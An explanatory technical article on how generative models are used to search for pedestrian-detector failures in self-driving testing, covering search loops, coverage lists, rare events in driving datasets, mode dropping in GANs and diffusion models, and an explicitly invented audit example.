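# What generative test models leave out, and what a failed search for perception failures can show

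## Searching a generator's images for perception failures

A self-driving car relies on perception models, neural networks that locate surrounding road users from camera images and other sensor data. One of these, the detector, puts a box around each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle in a camera image and attaches a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. A missed pedestrian can be fatal, so engineers look for the detector's mistakes before the software goes on the road. One method uses a generator, a second learned model that turns random numbers, and often a text or layout instruction, into images or video. Engineers search the generator's images for ones that the detector gets wrong. Sometimes they find none. Such a failed search may mean that the detector is sound, or only that the generator never produced the scenes on which the detector fails.

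The alternative to searching generated images is to drive and wait for failures, which takes too long. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are reliable. For deaths and injuries, it put the necessary distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had passed 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. That reaches the bottom of the range, but none of those miles tested a detector that engineers retrained last week. Some scenes are also very rare however far the cars drive, and Waymo (2026) gives a tornado and an elephant as examples. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*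 (2026) points out that engineers cannot collect many kinds of dangerous encounter on purpose without unacceptable risk, but they can generate images of a pedestrian stepping in front of the car as often as they like.

### One step of the search

Each step begins with an instruction and a latent vector, a list of random numbers that determines details the instruction doesn't specify, such as the colour of a coat or the position of a parked van. The instruction may be a sentence ("a pedestrian crossing a wet street at night") or a map marking which parts of the image should be road, building or person. The generator makes an image from the two, and the detector runs on it. The search program then scores the result by how close the detector came to failing, and uses the score to choose the next latent vector, the next instruction or both.

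*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. The score is the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the classifier gives 0.70 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog" for a picture of a cat, the score is 0.50. A score of zero means the two confidences are equal, and a negative score means the classifier is wrong. The program starts from an image that the classifier gets right and makes a population of variants by adding noise to its latent vector: z′ = z + δε, where ε is a vector of standard normal random numbers and δ sets the size of the step. In each round it keeps the lowest-scoring vectors, splices pairs of them together, adds fresh noise, and doubles δ if the lowest score has stopped falling.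 It stops at the first negative score or when the budget runs out. For a pedestrian detector, a natural score is the highest confidence of any box on the pedestrian minus the confidence at which the car's software starts to act on a box.

A search can also change only the instructions given to the generator. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) used a text-to-image model to produce pictures of an object, such as a fly, and collected those that a classifier got wrong. A captioning model then described these pictures, and the descriptions became new instructions. The classifier got 0.48% of images wrong when the instruction was "A realistic photograph of a fly", and 4.11% when "it is on a flower" was added.

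All of this assumes that the image shows what the instruction asked for, so a person needs to look at each apparent failure before it counts. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators who looked at test images of animals and everyday objects still found the original object in 79% of the images from the paper's own method, HyNeA, but in only 29% and 46% of those from two older methods.

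### The generators

Engineers have run such searches on several types of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. One makes images from random vectors, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The images can be very realistic, but training is unstable and can end in mode collapse, where the outputs are mostly limited to a few of the kinds of image in the training data.

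A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress each image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Training also keeps the vectors close to a standard distribution, so that decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a plausible image. Because a VAE can encode a real photograph, a search can start from one.

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images step by step, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, often guided by a text instruction. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion models train more stably than GANs and better resist mode collapse. Diffusion models can still leave out parts of their training data.

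A driving world model generates the continuation of a driving scene, usually as video, from the current view and the car's own movements. Many are diffusion models. Waymo's model responds to driving actions, scene layouts and plain language, and produces lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images. The company built it on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, reasoning that a model trained only on a fleet's own recordings learns from limited experience. Testing is an established use of driving world models. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, lists evaluation under rare or hazardous conditions alongside the production of training data.

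### Distributions, range and failures

The operating distribution, p, describes how often each kind of image occurs where the vehicle will drive. The generator distribution, q, describes how often each kind occurs when engineers sample the generator normally, with its usual mix of instructions. For any kind of image A, such as "pedestrian half hidden by an open car door", p(A) is its share of the images from real driving and q(A) is its share of the generator's output. The failure set, F, contains the images on which the detector fails, so p(F) is the detector's failure rate on the road.

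A generator's range is the set of images it can output for any permitted input. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) defines a test generator as a mapping from a latent space to test inputs. It also describes a degenerate generator that always outputs the same failing test. Every output exposes a failure, but the range is a single input, so a high failure rate does not show that a generator has a large range.

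Maryam and colleagues permit only latent vectors in which every number stays within the limits seen during the generator's training, to prevent unrealistic images. This precaution is sensible, but it also excludes some images the generator could produce.

The letters p and q come from the literature on safety validation. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use p for how likely a disturbance is in the real environment and q for the distribution testers sample from when failures are too rare to wait for. They require q to be positive wherever p is positive and the system fails, so that every failure that can happen in reality has some chance of appearing in the test. In the methods they survey, testers construct q and can make it meet this condition. With a learned generator, training determines q, and nobody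 has a list of where it is zero.

Even if q(A) is positive, it may be too small for a search to find A. If q(A) is one in ten million, 40,000 ordinary samples will contain 0.004 images of kind A on average. A search guided by a score can do better than ordinary sampling if the score falls steadily on the way to A, but it has little advantage if the score gives no indication of where A is.

### Three explanations of a failed search

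A search may find nothing for three reasons. The detector may have no failure of the kind sought, the search may have missed images that the generator can produce and the detector would fail on, or the generator may not produce such images at all. Different reasons can apply to different situations in the same search. For example, a detector may work well on pedestrians in daylight but fail on some at dusk, in images the search missed, and on wheelchair users, whom the generator never depicts.

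A search can miss failures because its budget runs out or because it settles on a region where scores are low but never drop below zero. Maryam and colleagues warn that keeping only a few of the best candidates in each round speeds up the search but risks such premature convergence. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticizes falsification, the general name for searching for individual failures, because its methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

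The choice of search method can make a large difference. Weissl and colleagues ran HyNeA and an older method on the same road-scene diffusion model, with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, as the model under test. HyNeA changed the class of every detection it was scored on, using an average of about 6 detector runs per test image. The older method changed about 72% and needed about 232 runs. HyNeA also trains a small extra network for each test image and attaches it to the generator, so it may reach images outside the original generator's range, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method. The human check described above did not include road scenes, so some of these "failures" may be images in which people would also struggle to recognise the object.

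If the generator does not produce the failure, the remedy depends on why. The failure may lie outside the generator's range, meaning that no permitted latent vector and instruction produce it. This can happen with generators that follow layout maps, because they learn to do so from pairs of images and maps. Weissl and colleagues write that the coverage of those pairs limits the test inputs such a generator can make. More searching will not help in this case, so engineers need a generator with different training data, or images from another source, such as a test track.

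Alternatively, the failure is within the generator's range but has negligible probability. In the fly images of Wiles and colleagues, the error rate depended heavily on the instruction. With the plain instruction, the classifier mistook the fly for a bee in 0.0014% of images, about one in 70,000. With a flower added to the instruction, it made this mistake in 0.72%, about one in 140. A tester who stopped after 10,000 images from the plain instruction would probably have found no such mistake. A different way of sampling helps in such a case, such as using a more specific instruction or a score that leads the search towards the rare kind of image.

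These two cases can look the same from the outside. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that when two existing world models, Vista and GEM, were given dashcam footage from shortly before real crashes, they often generated a future without a collision. The paper attributes this to training datasets such as nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings, which contain almost only drives that ended safely. But a handful of samples with safe endings isn't enough to tell whether a crash is impossible for the model or just very unlikely. The paper's remedy, retraining on real accident videos alongside routine driving, would help in either case, but it would take much more work than writing a new instruction.

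The easiest gap to close is a case missing from the search's prompts. If no prompt mentions a person on crutches, the generator may rarely draw one even though it can. Once somebody notices the omission, they can fix it by adding a line of text.

Testers need a record of the instructions and a separate record of what the images contain, because generators do not always comply. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a generator that was asked for a pedestrian in a red shirt and sometimes produced red shoes or trousers instead. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this record-keeping to world-model testing by counting the conditions that testers requested, the conditions that the generated runs realised, and the realised conditions that are valid evidence, free of duplicates and artefacts. In its main experiment, the simulator fully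 realised 304 of 360 requests and only partly realised the other 56, so a tester with only the list of requests would have wrongly counted all 360 as fully realised.

### An invented audit

The arithmetic from here on uses one example, in which the company, its models and all the numbers are invented. The company wants to run driverless shuttles in one city and has to decide whether its pedestrian detector is good enough. It trained the detector on a public driving dataset. To test the detector, it uses a diffusion model that its engineers trained on the same dataset, which takes a sentence and a layout map as input.

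That arrangement is convenient and quite realistic. Public driving data with labelled road users can train both models, and *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists nuScenes as the dataset for several driving image generators, including BEVControl, Drive-WM and SimGen. But when the models share data, a gap in it can affect both. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) describe rare events and other safety-critical interactions as still sparse, even though large driving logs now exist. If the invented company's dataset has very few pedestrians of some kind, the detector may never have learned to find them and the generator may never have learned to draw them.

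In the invented audit, a miss is an image in which a pedestrian is at least 60 pixels tall and at least half visible, but the detector puts no box on that person with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The engineers write 200 instructions, and the search generates 200 images for each, 40,000 in all, using the detector's confidence as its score. It finds no misses.

The company wants to include that result in its safety case, the document arguing that the shuttles are fit for the road. The audit has to determine how strongly this failed search supports the claim that the detector will rarely miss a pedestrian in the city's real traffic.

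## Listing the events the search must reach and counting them in the training data

A failed search is evidence only about the events it reached, so the shuttle company needs a list of the events it should have reached. The company should write this list before anyone looks through the generator's images, or the list will end up favouring events the generator draws well. It should then count the examples of each event in the generator's training data. The generator is most likely to leave out events with few or no examples.

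### Writing the coverage list

The list starts from the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) describes each condition by a variable with a stated range. Its examples for pedestrian detection are time of day (6 am to 6 pm), weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and distance to the pedestrian. Choosing one value for each variable defines a subgroup. The paper then compares the subgroup's share of the training data with its share of the conditions on the road.

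An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one subgroup. The overall rate is R = Σ p(o)R(o), where R(o) is the miss rate in subgroup o and p(o) is the subgroup's share. If wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the pedestrians in a city and the detector misses half of them, those misses add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

A list for a pedestrian detector starts with kinds of people, such as adults, children, wheelchair users and road workers. It then covers their appearance, including posture, clothing and any large object they carry, followed by distance, weather and light. The invented company chooses six variables: 8 kinds of person, 5 postures, 4 distance bands, 4 kinds of light, 4 states of the weather and road surface (one of which is standing water) and 3 speed limits.

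Writing the list exposes a fault in the company's definition of a miss, which counts only pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. Someone lying across the lane is perhaps 40 centimetres high. At the distance where a standing adult is 60 pixels tall, that person is about 14 pixels tall, so the definition excludes nearly everyone on the ground. The company changes the threshold to 60 pixels along the longer side of the box. Rescoring the 40,000 images still gives no misses, but none of the 200 instructions had specified a person on the ground.

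### Combinations and incident records

Conditions that cause no trouble separately can cause a failure together. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a tractor-trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both common, but a list that includes them only as separate entries would not prompt anyone to test them together.

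Incident records are a good source of such combinations. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles because on higher-speed roads they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

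The car detected the water, so this was not a missed detection. The recall report contains nothing about what Waymo had simulated beforehand. The event still shows why a list needs to include combinations of conditions. Testers could tick off "flooded road" and "40 mph road" without ever testing a flooded 40 mph road.

Speed also matters to a perception test because it determines how far away the detector must find something. A car braking at a steady 4 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 40 metres from 40 mph. If the detector first finds a person standing in flood water when the car is 25 metres away, the car can stop in time from 25 mph but not from 40 mph.

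Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The invented company's six variables give 8 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 7,680 full combinations, but only 319 pairs of values, such as "standing water" with "40 mph". Each instruction sets all six variables, so it covers 15 pairs. In principle, 40 instructions could cover every pair, while covering all 1,900 triples would take at least 160. The company's 200 instructions, which its engineers wrote from experience, cover 231 of the 319 pairs. The 88 missing pairs include all 23 that involve a person lying down.

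### Combinatorial coverage of latent features

A variable can go on the list only if somebody thinks of it. An alternative is to use the latent variables of a generative model, which already describe how the training images differ. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) proposed dividing the range of each latent variable into k sections of equal probability and requiring at least one test image in every combination of sections. With κ latent variables there are k^κ combinations, around 10^81 for some small image datasets, which is far too many to cover.

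*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) made the idea practical by counting only combinations of a few latent variables at a time. The method trains a VAE on the same data as the network under test. A filter first discards test images that look unlike the training data. The VAE encodes each remaining image as a latent vector, and the method ignores latent variables that carry almost no information. It divides each of the other variables into intervals of equal probability. It then calculates the share of possible t-way combinations (one interval from each of t variables) that the test images occupy.

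Their small worked example has four test images of simple shapes. The filter discards one, which is entirely black. The VAE has five informative latent variables, each divided into four intervals, so there are 20 intervals to cover when t = 1. The three remaining images occupy 11 of them, or 55%. Two more images, which the VAE generates from the missing intervals, bring coverage to 100%.

CIT4DNN uses this measurement to generate tests. It chooses combinations of intervals that together include every feasible t-way combination, picks a latent vector from each and decodes it into an image. On road images from a driving simulator, the VAE had 23 informative latent variables. With 20 intervals per variable, there are up to 14.2 million three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the feasible ones with about 26,000 images in 65 seconds, while random sampling needed about 99,000 images and seven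 times as long.

This is an efficient way to vary what the generator has learned, but a test can cover 100% of the latent space and still miss much of what appears on the road. On those simulator images, Dola and colleagues also measured the share of real test images that had a generated image close by, comparing them by the features of an image-recognition network. The share was 27.4% for the kind of VAE they used. The exact number depends on the features and the number of samples, but the 100% figure alone would not have shown a tester that coverage of the real test images was so low.

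Events missing from the training data are a more basic problem. *Input Distribution Coverage* uses the training data in place of a specification of what the network must handle. If those data contain no overturned lorry, no combination of intervals represents one. The filter might also exclude a photograph of an overturned lorry from the calculation because it is unlike the training data. Filtering is still justified, because unrealistic images would otherwise inflate the coverage, and *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the VAE's encoding is usable only for images that follow its training distribution.

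The latent variables also have no names. One may mix brightness with road curvature, so the company cannot learn from a coverage figure whether the tests included wheelchair users. Rarity in the latent space can also differ from rarity on the road. When Dola and colleagues restricted CIT4DNN to very improbable latent vectors, it found about four times as many failures on handwritten digits (3,145 against 768, from slightly more tests), but almost the same number on driving images (1,559 against 1,567). The company can use latent coverage to find variation that its engineers forgot to list, but it still needs the written list for events that the data may lack.

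### Counting the list in a dataset

Examples run out quickly in nuScenes, which *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used driving datasets. The dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and Scale AI's annotators drew boxes around the objects at two moments in each second. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* reproduces the published counts for about 1.17 million of the 1.4 million boxes. Scale AI gives the same figures for cars and adults.

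| Label | Boxes | Share of the boxes counted | Class in the detection challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% | Car |
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.9% | Pedestrian |
| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% | None |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% | Pedestrian |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% | None |
| Wheelchair user | 503 | 0.04% | None |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% | None |

Cars outnumber ambulances by about 10,000 to one, and the box counts for rare classes overstate how many different objects the data contains. An object that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances, and the 503 wheelchair boxes from as few as 13 people. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish between subgroups that are missing from the data and subgroups whose images show little visual diversity. Counting boxes detects only the first problem, so testers should also count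 separate objects and separate recordings.

The last column of the table comes from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020), in the supplement to *nuScenes*. For the dataset's public detection challenge, they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. They merged children into the pedestrian class and left out wheelchair users. A good pedestrian score in that challenge therefore gives no information about how well a detector finds wheelchair users, and a detector trained only on the challenge's ten classes has no wheelchair boxes to learn from.

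Labels also need checking against the wording of the list. In nuScenes, "sitting" and "lying down" share one label, with 13,939 boxes, so the count cannot separate a person sitting on a bench from one lying on the road. A scene counts as rainy if there are raindrops on the windscreen, whether or not rain is falling. The data card gives the weather as rain or clear, so the list for a city with snowy winters would have to show zero for snow. Light should be counted separately because it can have a large effect. Two camera-only detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested had 55% and 58% lower average precision at night than over the whole validation set.

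Counting by hand is slow when the list is long. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, used a language model to extract scene elements from the text annotations of many driving datasets, and gave each element e a rarity score:

r(e) = log((N + α)/(nₑ + α))

Here N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite when nₑ is zero. They added up the scores in each image, with a correction for images that list many objects, and people reviewed the top 1.25%. Animals were the least frequent of their fourteen sub-categories. The same score could help the company decide which entries to examine first. But it can rank an event that is absent from the data only if somebody has already listed it, so extracting elements from the data cannot replace writing the list.

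### How often a rare event appears

If each frame is an independent draw and an event occurs in a fraction f of frames, the expected number of examples in N frames is Nf, and the chance of none is (1 − f)^N, or about e^(−Nf). Suppose the invented company's dataset has 30,000 frames and an event occurs in one frame in 10,000. The company should expect three examples, and the chance of none is about e^(−3), or 5%.

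But frames from the same recording are not independent, which changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the 30,000 frames come from 750 recordings of 40 frames each, and the event fills an entire recording whenever it occurs. It then occurs in one recording in 10,000, and the chance that all 750 lack it is about 93%. The expected number of frames is still three, because a dataset that contains the event usually contains 40 frames of it.

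Training and sampling can then make a rare event rarer in the generator's output. If the event occurs in one road image in 10,000 and the generator produces it a tenth as often, it appears in one generated image in 100,000. A tester would need about 100,000 ordinary draws to expect one example, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. With 40,000 draws, the chance of seeing none is 67%.

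One example may not reveal a failure either. If the detector misses one in ten of these images, the tester needs about a million ordinary draws to expect one miss.

### Why driving logs lack crashes

Some counts would stay close to zero however much ordinary driving a company recorded, because the drivers and safety operators who record the data brake or steer away from most conflicts. Qu, Huang and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2026) point out that a driving world model can predict only what its training data contain.

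*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, published in November 2026, measured how often Vista and GEM leave out a crash, using 100 real dashcam recordings that end with the camera car in a collision. The researchers gave each model a single frame from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact, along with the path the car took from there. They watched the generated videos and recorded whether a collision occurred. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own model, retrained with accident videos, did so in 86%.

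The two older models left out the crash in several ways. Most often the generated camera car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In other videos the vehicles kept pace with each other or the scene froze, and in one example a van on a collision course vanished. Such a video can look realistic without the event the tester wanted, so a check of image quality would not catch the problem.

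The retrained model generated few collisions from uneventful footage. It did so in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same accident dataset, compared with 2% for each older model, and no model exceeded 1% on 100 nuScenes clips. The crash videos may not explain the whole gap, because the retrained model's training also gave extra weight to the areas around other road users and included other footage from the dataset that supplied the test scenes.

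Before the researchers repeated some of the turning manoeuvres, about 40% of the model's training clips showed crashes, far above the share of crashes in real driving. Testers can use such a model to produce crashes, but they shouldn't use the crash rate in its output to estimate the rate on the road.

Simulators are another source of the missing events. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) combined 4 million real video samples from the OpenDV dataset and 85,000 from the NAVSIM dataset with 88,000 samples from the driving simulator CARLA. A competent driving program produced some of the simulated driving. The rest came from a program that chose steering and speed at random, which produced behaviour that real logs lack. The simulated samples were about 2% of the total.

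The ReSim paper tested its model on 540 samples from Waymo's public dataset, which the model had not seen, and measured how far the motion in the generated video departed from the intended path. Given an expert driver's path, the model had an error of 1.18 when trained without the simulator data and 0.86 when trained with it, compared with 1.89 for Vista and 0.58 for real video. People who compared videos of poor driving also preferred ReSim to the other models, both for realism and for following the specified path. But the error scores cover only expert driving, so they show that simulator data improved control but don't measure how often the model produces crashes.

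A pedestrian detector must also handle the aftermath of a crash. A shuttle that never hits anything may still come upon someone else's accident, with a van on its side, debris across the lane, people lying or kneeling on the road and others standing among the vehicles. Collision counts and path errors do not show whether a generator can draw such a scene. Accident videos that stop soon after impact would not contain these scenes, so the company should count aftermath separately from crashes. A simulator can supply the arrangement of people and vehicles, but Yang and colleagues note a large visual gap between simulated and real scenes, so a detector might miss a simulated person for reasons that would not apply to a real one.

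### Events that the controls cannot describe

Even an event in the training data can be hard to request. In a layout map, each region or box carries a code for its class. A map that uses the ten nuScenes detection classes has no code for a wheelchair user, an animal, debris or an ambulance. An engineer could mark the wheelchair user as a pedestrian, but the generator learned that code mostly from people on foot.

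Orientation and posture can also be missing from the vocabulary. The retrained model in the survivorship study accepts flat boxes in the image, with one colour for each road user's class and another for its identity. The boxes specify a car's location and apparent size, but they cannot specify that it is on its roof. An engineer can suggest a person on the ground by drawing a wide, low pedestrian box. Whether the generator then draws someone lying down or several people standing far away depends on which training images had similar boxes.

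A text instruction can fill some of these gaps if the generator accepts one, but it can conflict with the map. If the text describes a man lying in the road and the map contains a tall, narrow pedestrian box, the engineer cannot tell in advance which the generator will follow. Adding a new code to the map requires labelled examples and retraining, so the company must again count how many examples it has.

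For every entry on its list, the invented company therefore records how many separate recordings contain it and whether the text or the map can express it. Wheelchair users appear in 3 of the 750 recordings. They have no code of their own on the map, though a text instruction can mention them. People lying on the road appear in none of the recordings, and the map's only code for people is "pedestrian".

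## How training and sampling lose parts of the data

Three of the invented company's 750 training recordings contain a wheelchair user. If those users stay in view throughout, they appear in 0.4% of the training images. A generator that matched its training data exactly would draw a wheelchair user about 160 times in 40,000 ordinary samples. Real generators often draw rare things less frequently than they appear in the training data, and sometimes never draw them. This is called mode dropping. The company's generator is a diffusion model, but the causes are easiest to see in GANs.

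### What a GAN's objective rewards

In a GAN, the generator G turns a random vector z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. The classic objective is

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real training image and E is an average. G does not appear in the first term, so the generator's updates come only from images it has just made. If it has made no wheelchair users, no update improves its drawing of them.

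The discriminator does somewhat discourage omissions, but indirectly. Let r(x) be how often an image like x occurs in the training data, and q(x) how often the generator makes one. The ideal discriminator outputs D(x) = r(x)/(r(x) + q(x)), which is 0.5 everywhere if the generator matches the data. If the generator drops the wheelchair users and makes everything else slightly too often, D for everything else falls to 0.499. This change is tiny and doesn't show what is missing.

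In practice, engineers usually train the generator to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, because the classic version can give very weak gradients. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) points out that each generated image then affects the update in proportion to 1 − D. If the generator draws a wheelchair user once in 10,000 images, the ideal discriminator is 98% sure that this image is real, since such images are much more common in the data than in the output. Its weight is therefore 0.024, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary image. Because images of wheelchair users are also rare in the output, they contribute only about one part in 200,000 of the total weight. The common images dominate every update and can gradually undo the parameter settings that produce the rare ones.

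*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes the same tendency in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With an ideal discriminator, the −log D version minimises the reverse KL divergence minus a bounded term. The reverse KL divergence is the average of log(q/r) over generated images, and dropping 0.4% of the data adds only log(1/0.996), or 0.004, to it. Maximum likelihood, an older training principle, minimises the average of log(r/q) over real images, which becomes infinite if the generator gives any of them zero probability. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) concludes that maximum likelihood does not allow mode dropping. But a generator can come close to dropping a mode with little penalty, since making wheelchair users ten times too rare adds only about 0.006 to the average.

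Changing the training objective can help a generator cover more of the data. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to compare each generated image with a real one rather than judge each separately. Under the classic objective, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Pairing creates a boundary near each real image, so that shortcut no longer works. On a test set with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits, training with the classic objective recovered 693 combinations and training with the paired one recovered all 1,000, using the same stabilising penalties. Because the combinations were equally common, the result doesn't show how well the paired objective would recover something that makes up 0.4% of the data.

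### Gaps between separate kinds of image

A GAN can also lose images because of the shape of its latent space. Its generator is a continuous function, so a small change in the latent vector makes a small change in the image. The latent space is connected, so a continuous path joins any two latent vectors. If one vector gives an empty road and another gives a road blocked by an overturned lorry, the images along the path must change gradually from one to the other, and some will contain a half-formed lorry. The generator can avoid such hybrids by dropping one of the two kinds of image, or make them rare by changing so abruptly between the two that very few latent vectors produce a hybrid.

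The Lipschitz constant L measures how abrupt a function g can be. It is the smallest number for which ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how large L must be for a generator to turn Gaussian noise into two separate round clusters. If each cluster has standard deviation σ, their centres are a distance m apart, and one holds a share λ of the data, then

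L ≥ σ exp(m²/(8σ²) − (Φ⁻¹(λ))²/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and equal clusters, L must be at least 90 when the centres are 6 apart and about 270,000 when they are 10 apart. Engineers often limit L to keep training stable, so stability comes at the expense of separating the clusters cleanly.

The function can be less abrupt when one cluster is rare. If that cluster holds 0.4% of the data, the two minimum values fall to 2.7 and about 8,000. But if L is too small, the error can be as large as the rare cluster. Salmona and colleagues also show that if two groups of images are a distance of 2L apart with nothing in between, and one holds 0.4% of the data, the generator must misplace at least 0.39% of the total probability. An overall quality score would barely change as a result, even if the error meant losing nearly all the images in the rare group.

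Filtering the outputs can remove hybrids but can't restore missing parts of the data. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020), which uses the discriminator to choose better latent vectors, notes that its method cannot recover modes that the generator cannot produce.

### The birthday-paradox test

In 2017 it was still unclear whether well-known GANs had this problem in practice, because their individual images looked good. Arora and Zhang (2017) tested for it in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* using the birthday paradox, which says that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator can make N equally likely images, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. They drew a sample, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through those pairs for near-duplicates. If samples of size s often contained one, they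 estimated that the generator could make about s² different images.

For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, a sample of about 400 images had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests that each could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, although the training set had over 200,000 images. For a third GAN, the sample had to be about 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For another GAN, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, duplicates appeared in samples of about 50 images for cars or frogs and about 500 for aeroplanes or ships. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators were not simply copying.

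The test's main limit is that it only estimates how many different images a generator makes. A generator could make millions of different images without ever showing a wheelchair user. The test can also underestimate that number. If one image has a 10% probability, 20 samples will probably contain a duplicate even if the generator also makes billions of other images. The VAE images that Arora and Zhang tried were too blurry to judge.

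### Rare images in diffusion models

A diffusion model's network learns to remove added noise by estimating the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The training objective includes every training image, so an image the network denoises badly adds to the loss, unlike in a GAN. Salmona and colleagues also found that diffusion models could produce well-separated clusters even though the network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. The sampler applies the network many times, so the complete function from noise to image can change much more abruptly than any one step.

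Rare images still have little influence on training. At noise level t, the avoidable part of the loss is

E[‖s(x, t) − s*(x, t)‖²]

where s is the network's estimate, s* is the true score, and the average runs over noisy training images. If wheelchair users appear in 0.4% of the images and the network's squared error on those images is ten times its error elsewhere, the average rises by only 3.6%. The network also has few examples from which to learn the right answer.

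Such errors can make rare images even rarer in the output. Early in sampling, the image is mostly noise, and a faint shape could become a person standing or a person in a wheelchair. The correct score reflects all the training images that could lie behind the noise, most of which show people on foot. A perfect score would still produce wheelchair users at the right rate, but a small error at this stage can turn a shape that would have become a wheelchair user into a person on foot.

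In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) measured this kind of loss on small photographs of 100 kinds of object. They thinned the dataset until the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest, trained several generators on about 15,700 images, and looked at the 20 rarest classes. A separate classifier counted an image only if it was confident of the class and the image resembled real examples. It accepted 71 of 1,958 real images as members of the rare classes, and 40 of 1,958 images from a standard diffusion model, or 56% as many, even though these classes were not especially rare. The diffusion model was a very small network, trained once, that also got the overall class frequencies badly wrong, and a larger one might do much better. It may also have generated some rare-class images that were too poor for the classifier to accept.

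Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) prove a more encouraging result in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They assume that real images lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible images. They show that even with a coarse estimate of the score, a diffusion model closely approximates a distribution that covers the whole surface. This distribution gives every small patch of the surface at least c times its true probability, where c is a constant that does not depend on the number of training images. Learning the surface takes less data than learning how often each kind of image occurs on it.

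The proof requires the probability density of real images to stay above some minimum everywhere on the surface, and c need not be close to 1. If c were 0.01, wheelchair users could appear 100 times less often than they should, and coverage would still count as complete. The company's diffusion model may therefore be able to draw every kind of person in its training data, but draw some too rarely for a search to find.

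### Guidance and truncation

Engineers often adjust sampling to make images look better or follow their instructions more closely, and these adjustments tend to reduce variety. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier steers each step towards images that it confidently recognises as the requested class. As Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, write it, the target distribution becomes

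p̃(x | y) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y | x)ˢ

where p(x | y) is the generator's distribution for class y, p(y | x) is the classifier's confidence, and s is the strength of the guidance.

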